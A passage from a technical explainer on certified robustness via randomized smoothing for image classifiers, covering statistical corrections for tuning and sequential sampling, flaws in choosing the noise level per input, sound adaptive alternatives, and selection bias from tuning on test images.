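Even for a grid of 640 combinations, like that of Salman and colleagues, the ceiling stays at about 3.6σ. Taking more draws can also restore the ceiling. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, give a formula for a closely related correction, which multiplies the required number of draws by 1 + ln K/ln(1/α). For K = 8, that means 130,103 draws instead of 100,000.

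The stricter level is hard to use in practice because the developer has to fix K in advance and count the settings they later abandon. If they try eight noise levels, dislike the results and add four more, they have no straightforward way to divide α afterwards, so fresh draws are the better choice.

The same two options appear outside image classification. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) certifies events over a whole run of a controller, such as staying within its limits. Its procedure requires the user to fix the event, the noise schedule and the stopping rule before sampling. If the user chooses the event after seeing the samples, the bound must cover all the candidate events at once.

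### Guessing the class before measuring its share

CERTIFY already separates one selection, the choice of class, from the measurement by using different noise draws for each. Cohen and colleagues found that 100 draws are enough to guess the class because f tends to return the same class on most draws. This separation is still standard. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), for example, uses it when applying smoothing to the fingerprints that platforms use to recognise known images.

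Using separate draws to choose the class and to estimate its probability lowers the limit on the chance of a false certificate. Suppose f returns "cat" on exactly half of all noisy copies and "dog" on the other half. No class has a majority, so any certificate would be false. If "cat" is chosen from the first 100 draws, a false certificate requires a large enough excess of "cat" in the next 100,000, which has a chance of at most 0.001. If the same 100,000 draws were used for both steps, an excess of either class could produce a false certificate, and the limit would be 0.002. Having more classes hardly raises this chance, because at most two can have probabilities near one half.

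Cohen and colleagues' prediction routine does use the same draws to choose the top class and to test it, but it accounts for this by using a two-sided test. The test checks whether the gap between the top two classes is too large to be plausible for a fair coin. With 100 draws split between cats and dogs and α = 0.001, the winner needs 67 votes, one more than a class named in advance would need.

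The finer radius formula, which also uses the runner-up's probability p_B, is harder to handle because it needs a lower bound for the leading class and an upper bound that covers every rival. Papers disagree about how to divide α among these bounds. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap* gives each class its own interval at level α/c, where c is the number of classes. On ImageNet, that level is one in a million. It argues that earlier work, including Voráček's, divided α incorrectly and that α/2 per interval is not enough. Voráček argues that two intervals are enough because the rival with the most votes has at least as many as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high.

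That argument looks sound if separate draws have already identified the leading class, because only two bounds can then fail. If the same draws also choose the leader, any class could become the leader by luck and have a lower bound that is too high, so the objection applies. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap* also relies on separate draws. It uses a first batch of 100 to sort the classes into groups, usually three to five, and a second batch of 10,000 to test the groups. It splits α among these groups instead of among all 1,000 classes.

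### Adding draws until a certificate appears

CERTIFY abstained on the harder photograph, where "cat" won 50,300 of 100,000 votes. If the share stayed at 50.3%, 300,000 votes would give L = 0.5002 and a certificate. A developer who planned 300,000 draws from the start may claim that certificate. But reaching 300,000 by extending a failed run twice means testing three times, which raises the limit on the failure probability from α to 3α.

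If a developer can check the bound an unlimited number of times, the chance of a false certificate has no useful limit. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far running averages stray, implies that a bound recomputed at the same α after every draw will eventually exceed the true probability. A developer who kept sampling would therefore at some point certify even the photograph on which f is split exactly in half.

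Flexible sampling is still useful because most images don't need 100,000 draws. If f returns "cat" every time and the target radius equals σ, 40 unanimous votes are enough at α = 0.001, provided the developer fixed the number 40 beforehand. With a sequential method, the developer can decide when to stop based on the votes so far and still keep the total failure probability at α.

Horváth and colleagues sample in stages. The user fixes a target radius and the stage sizes, for example four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 draws. Each stage uses fresh draws and tests the target at level α/4. If the test passes, the procedure stops and certifies that radius. If an upper confidence bound suggests that the target is out of reach, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it moves to the next stage. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and a target of 0.25, three quarters of the images needed only the first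 100 draws and 3% reached the last stage, which cut the total number of draws by a factor of 20. At a target of 0.75 the factor was only 6, because 100 draws cannot certify a radius of 3σ, so the first stage could only rule out images that seemed unable to reach the target.

Voráček replaces the fixed stages with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each draw, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α. The user can then check the interval after every draw, stop whenever it is conclusive, or continue after a disappointing result. Voráček builds such sequences in two ways.

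The simpler construction uses the union bound with unequal shares of α. It recomputes the interval only when the number of draws has doubled, and keeps the last interval in between. The k-th computation gets a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), so the shares are α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, and their total never exceeds α however long the sampling lasts. Because the number of doublings grows slowly, the intervals are only slightly wider than fixed-sample ones. Voráček proves that they narrow at the best possible rate.

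The second construction uses an imaginary betting game. For each candidate value p of the probability of "cat", a gambler starts with one coin and bets on each vote. A winning stake on "cat" pays 1/p times the stake and a winning stake on anything else pays 1/(1 − p), so if p is the true probability, no strategy makes money on average. The gambler bets the whole fortune on every vote, putting a share (H + ½)/(t + 1) on "cat" after H cats in t draws and the rest on anything else. Under Ville's inequality, the chance that the fortune in a fair game ever reaches 1/α coins is at most α. So when α = 0.001, the user can rule out p once the gambler has 1,000 coins. The bets don't depend on p, so the same sequence of bets tests every candidate, and the values not ruled out always form an interval.

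In the unanimous example above, the betting method needs 55 votes instead of 40 because it allows stopping at any time. Voráček also compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 by the average number of draws needed to decide whether an image reaches a target radius. At radius 0.5, betting took 531 draws, the union-bound sequence 635 and Horváth and colleagues' staged method 1,976. With a retrained network, the same test took 2,206, 2,665 and 4,150 draws respectively. Across three radii and both networks, the staged method needed between 1.2 and 3.7 times as many draws as betting. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses confidence sequences for classifiers that return scores instead of single votes.

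A confidence sequence makes it safe to check the results for one image repeatedly under one setting, but it does not correct for comparing settings. A developer who runs eight sequences for an image, one per noise level, and reports the best still has to run each at α/8 or rerun the chosen one with fresh noise draws.

### Allowing for false certificates in the accuracy

Even without tuning, 10,000 certificates at α = 0.001 may include a few false ones. This is unacceptable when a claim depends on many certificates holding at once, as in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) therefore divides α by the number of certificates, N, or uses the Holm correction, which is never worse. Holm's method tests the strongest result at α/N, the next at α/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure.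 In simulations, *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) found that Holm's advantage over dividing by N grows with N. Requiring all 10,000 certificates to hold at once would lower the ceiling on the certified radius to 3.60σ.

Deployment adds another chance of error, because g's prediction is estimated by a vote over a finite sample. If the certificate and the later prediction each fail with probability at most 0.001, the chance that a perturbation within the radius produces a different class is at most 0.002.

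Certified accuracy needs only a limit on the number of false certificates, and Cohen and colleagues derive one in their Appendix D. Let m be the number of test images and Y the number that CERTIFY classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. On some images g is not in fact both correct and robust at r. Each of these has a chance of at most α of getting into Y by mistake, and the mistakes are independent because each image has its own noise. Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent variables, then caps the total number of mistakes with probability at least 1 − ρ, where the user chooses ρ. Subtracting the cap from Y leaves certificates that must be true. The number of images on which g fails is unknown, so the derivation replaces it with m where necessary and arrives at

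certified accuracy ≥ [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

This correction lowered 49% to 48.0% for the 500 ImageNet images. It shrinks as the test set grows. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the 43% at σ = 0.50 and radius 0.5 becomes 42.80% with α = ρ = 0.001.

The formula can also account for using the same noise draws to choose σ and to certify. If a developer picks the best of eight noise levels on the test set and doesn't certify again, replacing ρ with ρ/8 makes all eight lower bounds hold together with 99.9% confidence, so the bound for the chosen σ holds too. This lowers the bound from 42.80% to 42.78%, so reusing the noise hardly affects the certified accuracy on these 10,000 images. The correction doesn't account for the error from testing only 10,000 images or the selection bias from choosing σ on them.

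## What goes wrong when the noise level is chosen separately for each input?

A shared σ is a compromise between easy and hard images. An easy image could keep its majority under heavy noise, but σ = 0.25 caps its radius at 0.95. An image near a decision boundary may keep its majority at σ = 0.25 and lose it at 0.5. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) shows one image whose best σ was about 0.37 when the shared value was 0.5, and another whose best σ was about 0.42 when the shared value was 0.25. Choosing σ separately for each image could therefore give larger radii on easy images and fewer errors on hard ones.

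Choosing σ separately for each input can invalidate the certificate, because the radius theorem compares the votes around x and x + δ under the same σ. If σ is computed from the input, which the attacker can alter, the altered image may get a different σ. It is then classified by a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate for x doesn't cover.

### Two certificates that contradict each other

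A one-dimensional example shows this. Suppose f returns B on the interval (−1, 1) and A everywhere else. For each input, a rule computes the radius at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.6 and keeps the σ that gives the larger radius. The probabilities below are exact, so there is no sampling error.

| Input | σ | Probability of B | Answer | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.954 | B | 0.845 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.468 | A | 0.128 |
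| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.655 | B | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.419 | A | 0.325 |

At 0, the rule sets σ = 0.5, and the smoothed classifier returns B with a certified radius of 0.845. The point 0.8 is within that radius, but there the rule sets σ = 1.6 and the classifier returns A. An attacker can therefore change the answer while staying within the certified radius, by moving the input from 0 to 0.8. If σ were 0.5 at both points, the classifier would return B at 0.8, as the theorem guarantees.

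The certificate at 0.8 is also false. It guarantees the answer A down to 0.475, but at 0.6 the rule selects σ = 0.5 and the answer is B. The rule switches from one σ to the other at about 0.71, so the answer at 0 actually holds up to that point.

Using more noise draws, a smaller α, or separate draws for choosing σ and for certifying would not help. These precautions guard against errors in estimating p_A, which is known exactly here.

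A developer who doesn't control the rule could still get a valid certificate by certifying x at every σ the rule might pick. If the class is the same at every σ, the smallest radius holds whichever σ the attacked input receives. But this defeats the purpose of choosing σ separately for each input. The photograph with radii of 0.58, 0.82 and 0.84 at three noise levels would get 0.58, less than it gets from a shared σ of 0.50. The input 0 in the example would get no certificate, because its class differs between the two noise levels.

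### Optimising σ by gradient ascent

Alfarra and colleagues search for the σ that maximises each input's radius. They use the finer radius formula, which includes the runner-up's probability p_B, and both p_A and p_B depend on σ. The search starts from the σ used in training. Each step adds noise to the input, computes the radius from the network's class probabilities and moves σ slightly in the direction that increases the radius. They write the noise as σ times a standard Gaussian vector so that they can differentiate through the network with respect to σ. Most of their experiments use a single noisy copy per step and up to several hundred steps. CERTIFY then runs at the chosen σ with its usual settings.

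On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, optimising σ for each input raised certified accuracy from 40.1% to 47.8% for networks trained by Cohen and colleagues' method, from 46.7% to 52.1% for adversarially trained networks and from 43.6% to 52.3% for MACER, all without retraining. Using the optimised σ in training too raised the figure for Cohen and colleagues' method to 50.4%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy for that method rose from 49.0% to 53.6% without retraining, and to 58.4% when training also used the optimised σ. Each accuracy figure is the best over several settings. The search increased certification time from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and from 109.5 to 136 seconds per ImageNet image.

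Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) make several criticisms of the optimiser, the most basic being that the radius often has no maximum. In the one-dimensional example, the radius at 0 shrinks to zero as σ rises to 1.48. Beyond that, the predicted class is A and the radius grows without limit. At σ = 10 the prediction is A with a radius of 14.1, although f itself returns B at 0. When there is no maximum, the σ that the search returns depends on the starting value and the number of steps. Alfarra and colleagues intend to preserve the class predicted at the starting σ, but their printed algorithm uses the top class at the current σ, so the class can change during the search.

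Súkeník and colleagues also object that one noisy copy gives a very unreliable gradient, and that the code limits the class probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.98, which the paper doesn't mention. This limit caps the certified radius estimated during the search at 2.05σ, whereas the final certification can reach 3.81σ. The search therefore tends to underestimate the radius for small values of σ, which usually produce the highest probabilities.

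These faults lead to a poor σ, which reduces the certified radius or the accuracy. The certificates would still be valid if an attacked input always got the same σ as the original. Súkeník and colleagues show that it can get a different one, using a two-dimensional version of the example in which f returns one class inside a disc of radius 1 and another class outside. For an input 50 units from the centre, enough steps of the search give a certified radius well over 50. The certified region therefore includes the centre of the disc, where a search starting at σ = 0.25 returns the other class.

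### Remembering past answers

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary certificate doesn't apply to their classifier, and they add a memory to restore consistency. The memory stores every input the classifier has received, along with the classifier's answer and the certified ball around the input. For each new input, the classifier computes σ, an answer and a radius as before, then checks them against every stored ball with a different answer.

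- If the new input lies inside such a ball, it takes the stored answer, and its own radius shrinks until its ball fits inside the stored one.
- If it lies outside but the two balls overlap, it keeps its answer, and its radius shrinks until they no longer overlap.

Suppose the input 0 arrives first in the one-dimensional example. The memory stores the answer B for every input within 0.845 of 0. When 0.8 arrives, the classifier would have returned A, but the memory changes this to B with a radius of 0.045, so the certificate at 0 holds.

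If 0.8 arrives first, the memory stores the answer A for everything from 0.475 to 1.125. The classifier now returns A at 0.8 instead of B. It still returns B at 0, but with a radius of 0.475 instead of 0.845. Its predictions and radii therefore depend on the order of the queries, as Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge.

An attacker can exploit this by sending inputs before the real ones. After a query at 0.8, a real input at 0.5 gets the answer A because it lies inside the stored ball. Without the earlier query, it would have gotten B with a radius of 0.497. Súkeník and colleagues therefore argue that a fair comparison would report the lowest certified accuracy over all orders of the test set.

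The memory also has practical drawbacks. Each query increases the storage needed and the number of comparisons for the next query. A guarantee holds only among devices that share a memory. Two phones with the same network but separate memories can give different answers inside a radius that one of them has certified, and wiping the memory invalidates all earlier certificates. An ordinary certificate, which uses the same σ for all inputs, holds on any device at any time and requires storing only the model.

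In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping balls with different answers. They attribute this mainly to the images being far apart compared with the radii. The memory therefore changed nothing, and the published radii are the ones that CERTIFY gave at each image's own σ. But a test set contains no attacked copies of its own images, which are the inputs for which overlapping balls with different answers would matter.

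Súkeník and colleagues illustrate the problem with an absurd scheme that uses a barely smoothed classifier and gives every CIFAR-10 test image a radius of 4 or 5. The 10,000 balls would almost certainly not clash, so the memory would enforce all of them, and certified accuracy at radius 4 would equal clean accuracy, far beyond any real method. Alfarra and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection and reply that oversized balls would cover later inputs of other classes and so reduce accuracy. This would happen in a system that receives enough queries, but a benchmark of 10,000 images would not reveal it. Once a memory enforces the certified radii, their size no longer depends on the smoothing theorem, and certified accuracy on a sparse test set stops being a useful measure.

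### How far σ may vary between neighbours

Could a rule avoid the memory by changing σ only slowly from one input to the next? Súkeník and colleagues worked out how slowly. Let σ₀ be the noise level at x and σ₁ a smaller one at the attacker's point, and let d be the number of input dimensions. If

ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 ln(1 − p_A)/d,

then knowing p_A at x is not enough to certify the attacker's point, however close it is. A simpler and slightly weaker form of the condition is

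σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p_A)/d)).

A similar condition applies when σ₁ is larger than σ₀. The table gives the largest drop in σ that the first condition does not rule out, as a percentage of σ₀, for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.4% | 7.6% | 9.2% | 10.8% |
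| CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, a 5% drop in σ anywhere inside the ball rules out a certificate. For ImageNet, the threshold is less than 1%.

This happens because σ can be inferred from the length of a high-dimensional noise vector. On CIFAR-10 the length is close to 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and close to 26.3 at σ = 0.475, with a spread of only about 0.35. A base classifier could return B on every point within 26.62 of x and A on every point further away. At σ = 0.5 it would return A on 99.9% of noisy copies of x, but at σ = 0.475 it would return B on about 81% of them, even though x has not changed. The same calculation gives a true limit of about a 3.9% drop in σ, slightly stricter than the table's 4.7%. For an attacker's point at some distance from x, the drop must be smaller still.

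A trained network is unlikely to behave like this one, so the result limits what can be proved from p_A and doesn't show that real images change class. Súkeník and colleagues argue that an optimiser this unstable is unlikely to keep σ within a few per cent across a whole ball. They don't measure how much σ varies on images or produce an attacked photograph that breaks a certificate, but these radii still lack the proof that a certificate requires.

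They also offer a rule that stays within the limits. It sets

σ(x) = σ_b exp(s(D(x) − m)),

where σ_b is a base noise level, D(x) is the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, m is a constant and s controls how fast σ may change. Moving x by a distance t changes D by at most t, so σ changes by a factor of at most e^(st). With s = 0.01, one of the two values in their main comparison, that is about 1% per unit of distance. The certification checks the largest and smallest σ possible at each distance and stops where either could overturn the majority.

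The benefit was small. On CIFAR-10, the rule certified some images at radii beyond the usual ceiling when the base noise level was 0.12 or 0.25, but it generally did worse than a shared σ at 0.50. Differences in clean accuracy were within the variation between runs. Súkeník and colleagues prove that for a given σ and p_A at x, their radius cannot exceed the ordinary one, so any gain must come from a better σ. Numerical problems kept them from applying the method to ImageNet.

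### Faster searches with the same gap

Later methods mostly improved the search. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) proposes Auto-Noise, which runs CERTIFY with 1,000 draws at each of eight noise levels σ from 0.12 to 1.0. It keeps the σ with the largest radius and certifies again at that σ with 100,000 draws. The selection adds 8,000 draws, or 8%. The second run gives a valid bound on p_A at the chosen σ, but nothing in the method ensures that an attacked image gets the same σ.

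The main method of Nandy and colleagues also computes the radius for a different classifier from the one that gives users their answer. It takes a network from ordinary adversarial training, recalculates some of its internal averages for images with noise at the chosen σ, and smooths the adapted network to obtain the radius. To preserve clean accuracy, users still receive the original network's answer. The radius would therefore not apply to that answer even with a shared σ.

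Kung and Chen (2024), in *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing Using Quasiconcave Optimization*, found a better way to search for σ. They plotted the radius against σ for individual images and found that it usually rises to a single peak and then falls, a shape called quasiconcave. For one CIFAR-10 network, this held for 98% of images. Only 7% had a concave curve, the stricter condition that makes gradient ascent reliable. When there is a single peak, a binary search can find it by testing whether the radius is rising or falling at the midpoint of the range, discarding the half without the peak, and repeating. Starting from the range 0.12–0.50, six rounds of 1,000 draws get within 0.006 of the best σ. The method, called QCRS, adds about 7% to the running time.

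The table shows what both methods reported for CIFAR-10 networks trained with Gaussian noise, with the figures of Alfarra and colleagues for comparison.

| Method | Certified at 0.5, shared σ | Certified at 0.5, σ per image | ACR, shared σ | ACR, σ per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfarra and colleagues | 40.1% | 47.8% | 0.591 | 0.784 |
| Auto-Noise | 40.4% | 60.2% | 0.494 | 0.821 |
| QCRS | 41% | 54% | 0.538 | 0.658 |

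The rows come from different experimental set-ups, so the gains are not strictly comparable. When Kung and Chen themselves ran the gradient method of Alfarra and colleagues, it reached only 44% at radius 0.5.

Unlike Nandy and colleagues, Kung and Chen discuss deployment. They note that it may require a consistent σ, and suggest either adding a memory, as Alfarra and colleagues do, or using one σ for every input. The memory brings back the dependence on past queries. A single σ makes the certificates sound, but each image then has the radius for that σ, and the larger radii in the table no longer apply. So the 54% is for a system with a memory, and should not be reported beside the 41% as if both came with the same guarantee.

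### Paying for adaptation with noise

The rules so far use the input without noise to choose σ, and the certificate does not account for this. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (NeurIPS 2024), Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues give the classifier only noisy observations of the input and account for each one in the certificate. Their proof uses differential privacy, the theory of how much a randomised computation reveals about its input.

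The classifier works in steps. Each step receives a copy of the input with fresh Gaussian noise, and may use the results of earlier steps to decide what to do. If the steps use noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the whole procedure has the same guarantee as ordinary smoothing at the σ given by

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

The radius is then σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is the probability that the complete procedure, including its adaptive choices, returns the leading class. For example, two steps at σ = 0.707 each are equivalent to one step at σ = 0.5, because the average of two independent noisy copies of the input at 0.707 carries as much information about the input as one copy at 0.5. The combined σ is still 0.5 when the second step depends on the first.

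An attacker can still influence the choice made after the first step, but only by shifting the noisy copy it is based on, and the formula already accounts for that shift. The method needs no memory, and the order of queries makes no difference.

Lyu and colleagues use two steps for images. In the first step, a network reads a noisy copy of the image and produces a mask, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The second step multiplies the image by the mask and adds new noise. The classifier then receives a weighted average of the two noisy versions.

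The mask helps against attackers who may change every colour value by up to a fixed amount r. Over d values, such a change can have a Euclidean length of r√d. After masking, its length is at most r times the Euclidean length of the mask, so the second step needs less noise for the same guarantee. If the mask keeps one ninth of the pixels and blanks the rest, the noise level can fall to a third. The mask gives no advantage against the Euclidean attacks in the rest of this discussion, because the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on pixels that the mask keeps.

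The method was tested on CIFAR-10 images pasted onto larger, irrelevant backgrounds. The table gives clean accuracy at σ = 0.5, averaged over three training runs. "Fixed mask" is a mask learned in training and then used for every image.

| Image size | Cohen and colleagues | Fixed mask | Súkeník and colleagues | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (no background) | 63.6% | 64.8% | 59.1% | 64.0% |
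| 64 × 64 | 63.0% | 62.5% | 45.1% | 69.9% |
| 96 × 96 | 56.6% | 59.5% | 10.8% | 69.8% |

Each run used only 200 test images, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gain at 96 × 96 is much too large to be chance, though the backgrounds were designed to favor a method that can ignore them. Lyu and colleagues accept only one earlier per-input method as sound without a memory, the slowly varying σ of Súkeník and colleagues. It did worse than ordinary smoothing at every size.

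In a more natural test, the classifier had to tell whether the mouth in a photograph of a face was slightly open. At σ = 0.5, accuracy rose from 91.0% to 94.3%, and certified accuracy against changes of up to 0.004 per colour value rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On unmodified ImageNet, where the relevant part of the picture is often large, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. Certification took about 26 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 12.

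This adaptation is sound, but it keeps the overall σ in the radius formula the same for every input, whereas Alfarra and colleagues wanted to vary it. An easy image therefore cannot get a larger maximum certified radius than a hard one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that differential privacy tools for budgets that change during a computation might allow σ to vary between inputs, but they leave this to future work.

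### Certifying the choice of σ

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) returns to varying the noise itself, giving each pixel i its own noise level σᵢ. Its theorem limits the length of the perturbation after each change δᵢ is divided by σᵢ. The certified region is therefore an ellipsoid, wider in the directions with more noise, and the smallest σᵢ sets the radius of the largest ball inside it. The paper reports relative improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii.

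The theorem applies directly to a noise pattern shared by all images, because using one amounts to rescaling the pixels before ordinary smoothing. Computing a pattern from each image creates the same problem as a per-image σ. In the theorem, the attacked image is smoothed with the clean image's pattern, so a system that computes a new pattern for the attacked image needs an additional mechanism to keep the two patterns the same.

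*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) supplies that missing step for σ. The paper observes that σ only has to be constant throughout the ball that the certificate covers. Inside such a ball, the adaptive classifier is identical to one with a fixed σ, so the ordinary theorem applies. In the one-dimensional example, σ stays at 0.5 up to a distance of about 0.71 from 0. The valid radius is the smaller of 0.71 and 0.845, so it is 0.71, the distance at which the answer changes.

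For images, nobody knows where the rule for choosing σ switches from one noise level to another. One method therefore treats the choice as a classification problem, with the candidate noise levels as classes, and smooths that classifier too.

1. A selector network, smoothed with a fixed noise level at least as large as any candidate, picks σ for the input. CERTIFY gives the radius within which this choice cannot change.
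2. The image classifier, smoothed with the chosen σ, picks the class. CERTIFY gives the radius within which the class cannot change at that σ.
3. The smaller of the two radii is the certified radius.

Each run of CERTIFY uses a failure probability of α/2, so that the total stays at α. For the cat photograph with 99,000 votes, this would reduce the radius of 1.145 by only about 0.001. A selector that picks a poor σ reduces the radius or the accuracy but can't make the certificate false. If the selector's choice varies between two noise levels, the radius is small or there is none.

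Sun and colleagues say their method avoids the limits described by Súkeník and colleagues because it uses a different method of proof. The main reason seems to be that σ is constant within the certified ball. The limits apply where neighbouring points receive different noise levels, and Súkeník and colleagues note that when the two levels are equal, the worst classifier is again the ordinary linear one. The selector may therefore switch between very different values of σ, as long as it does so outside the certified ball.

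To train the selector, they roughly certify each training image at every candidate σ, using only 100 draws, and label the image with the σ that gives the largest radius. The selector learns to predict these labels from noisy images. This uses the same signal as Auto-Noise, but the search happens before deployment, and the choice of σ at test time is itself certified.

On CIFAR-10 the method did well at both small and large radii, which was not possible with any shared σ. Compared with earlier per-input methods, it raised certified accuracy by 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and by 8.6% at 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figures are relative improvements, so a 15.6% rise would take certified accuracy from 50% to about 58%. The second smoothed model adds about 60% to the computation at test time, far more than the 7% or 8% added by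 the faster searches, but certifying the radii requires no record of past queries.

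## How much does tuning on the test set inflate certified accuracy?

A developer who tunes one shared σ on the test images and then certifies with fresh noise gets valid certificates, but the reported certified accuracy is probably too high. The size of the error depends on how many images the test set has, how many settings the developer compared, and how much those settings really differ. For a choice among three or four noise levels, it is usually well under a percentage point. For a long search over training settings, scored on only 500 images, one or two points is a reasonable guess.

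### The best of twenty equal settings

Suppose a smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% on images in general. Its score on m images has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/m), which is 2.2 percentage points for 500 images and 0.5 for 10,000. A single score is as likely to be too low as too high.

Suppose a developer measures twenty settings on the test set, all with a true certified accuracy of 50%, and reports the best score. If the measurement errors are independent, the best score is on average 1.87 standard errors too high. The reported score therefore averages 54.2% with 500 images and 50.9% with 10,000. The excess is entirely selection bias, because all the settings are equally good.

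The table gives this expected excess, in percentage points, for other numbers of settings, along with an upper limit explained below the table. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos ran 300 trials per benchmark in an experiment described later in this section, and the grid of Salman and colleagues had 640 combinations.

| Settings K | Expected excess, 500 images | Upper limit, 500 images | Expected excess, 10,000 images | Upper limit, 10,000 images |
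|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 640 | 7.0 | 10.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Tuning over 640 settings instead of 20 inflates certified accuracy by less than 3 additional percentage points on a test set of 500 images. Cutting the test set from 10,000 images to 500 multiplies the inflation by 4.5, regardless of the number of settings.

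The upper limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random numbers. For a setting fixed in advance, the chance that its score on m images misses its true accuracy by more than t is at most 2exp(−2mt²). By the union bound, the chance that at least one of K settings misses by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this total equal to δ and solving for t gives

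t = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2m)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all K scores are within t of their true values, so the selected setting's score is too, whatever rule was used to select it. The table uses δ = 0.05. The limit holds even if the scores depend on each other, but it is loose. For a single setting on 500 images, it allows an error of 6.1 points, while the usual 95% margin is 4.4. It also requires the developer to fix the K settings before looking at any test scores. A developer who adds settings in response to the scores has to count every setting they might have tried, which can be a very large number.

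Selection inflates the average certified radius (ACR) in the same way. Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50 imply that certified radii vary between images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6. If twenty settings were equally good, the highest ACR measured on 500 images would then be about 0.05 too high, which is a tenth of that model's ACR of 0.491.

### Shared images and real differences

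Assuming that the settings' errors are independent is pessimistic, because developers score every setting on the same images. If the sample happens to contain too many easy images, all the scores rise. The published figure is then too high, but this part of the error isn't selection bias, because it favors no setting over the others. Only images on which the settings disagree can change which one scores highest.

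Suppose that, for any two of the twenty settings, one image in ten is certified correctly under one setting but not the other. At 50% accuracy, their scores then have a correlation of 0.8. This multiplies the expected excess by √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45, reducing it from 4.2 points to 1.9 on 500 images and from 0.9 to 0.4 on 10,000.

An appendix by Lyu and colleagues contains an example of a shared error. They measured the clean accuracy of ordinary smoothed classifiers on 200, 500 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Accuracy was about 2 points lower on the 200 images than on the larger samples, a difference smaller than the standard error of over 3 points. But the 200 images were harder for both the training settings that Lyu and colleagues had chosen and those of Cohen and colleagues, so the former still won by about 3 points, as they did on the larger samples.

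Cohen and colleagues, whose numbers are the most cited in the field, write that they certified the full CIFAR-10 test set. In the same appendix, Lyu and colleagues report that the released code certifies a subset of 500 images. Accuracies on the two sets are close, so the published values don't show which account is right. The difference matters because choosing σ on 500 images risks far more selection bias than choosing it on 10,000.

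Real differences between settings shrink the bias further. Take two settings, let Δ be the true advantage of the better one, and let s be the standard error of the difference between their measured scores. The expected excess in the winner's score is

sφ(Δ/s),

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 42% at σ = 0.25 and 43% at σ = 0.50. Suppose the true difference is one point and the two classifiers disagree on a fifth of the images. On 500 images s is 2.0 points and the excess is 0.7 points. On 10,000 images s is 0.45 points and the excess is only about 0.01. Twenty times as many images reduce the excess almost fiftyfold, because σ = 0.50 now wins nearly every time on its merits.

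Cohen and colleagues used 500 ImageNet images and reported certified accuracy at radius 0.5 of 49%, 46% and 38% for the three noise levels. Suppose the true gap between the best two is 3 points and their results differ on a fifth of the images. Choosing the noise level that scores best on these images then adds less than 0.3 points to the 49%, and the third noise level would hardly ever be chosen. The margin of error from the small sample is much larger, at 4.4 points.

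A gain can be too large for selection on the test set to explain. Salman and colleagues' best model for radius 0.5 scored 58%, 15 points above the earlier result. Even if they had scored all 640 combinations on just 500 images, the table's upper limit on inflation would be 10.1 points.

### Certified training tuned on test and validation images

The most direct measurement of this effect on certified accuracy uses a different kind of certificate from randomized smoothing. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) studied networks certified with the help of interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts with the interval of values an attacker could give each pixel and computes, layer by layer, intervals that contain every value the network could then produce. If the correct class's score stays above all the others throughout these intervals,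 no allowed change can alter the answer. The intervals tend to grow much wider than necessary, so developers train the network to keep them narrow, which lowers clean accuracy. In this study, the attacker may change every colour value by up to 2/255 or, in a harder version, 8/255.

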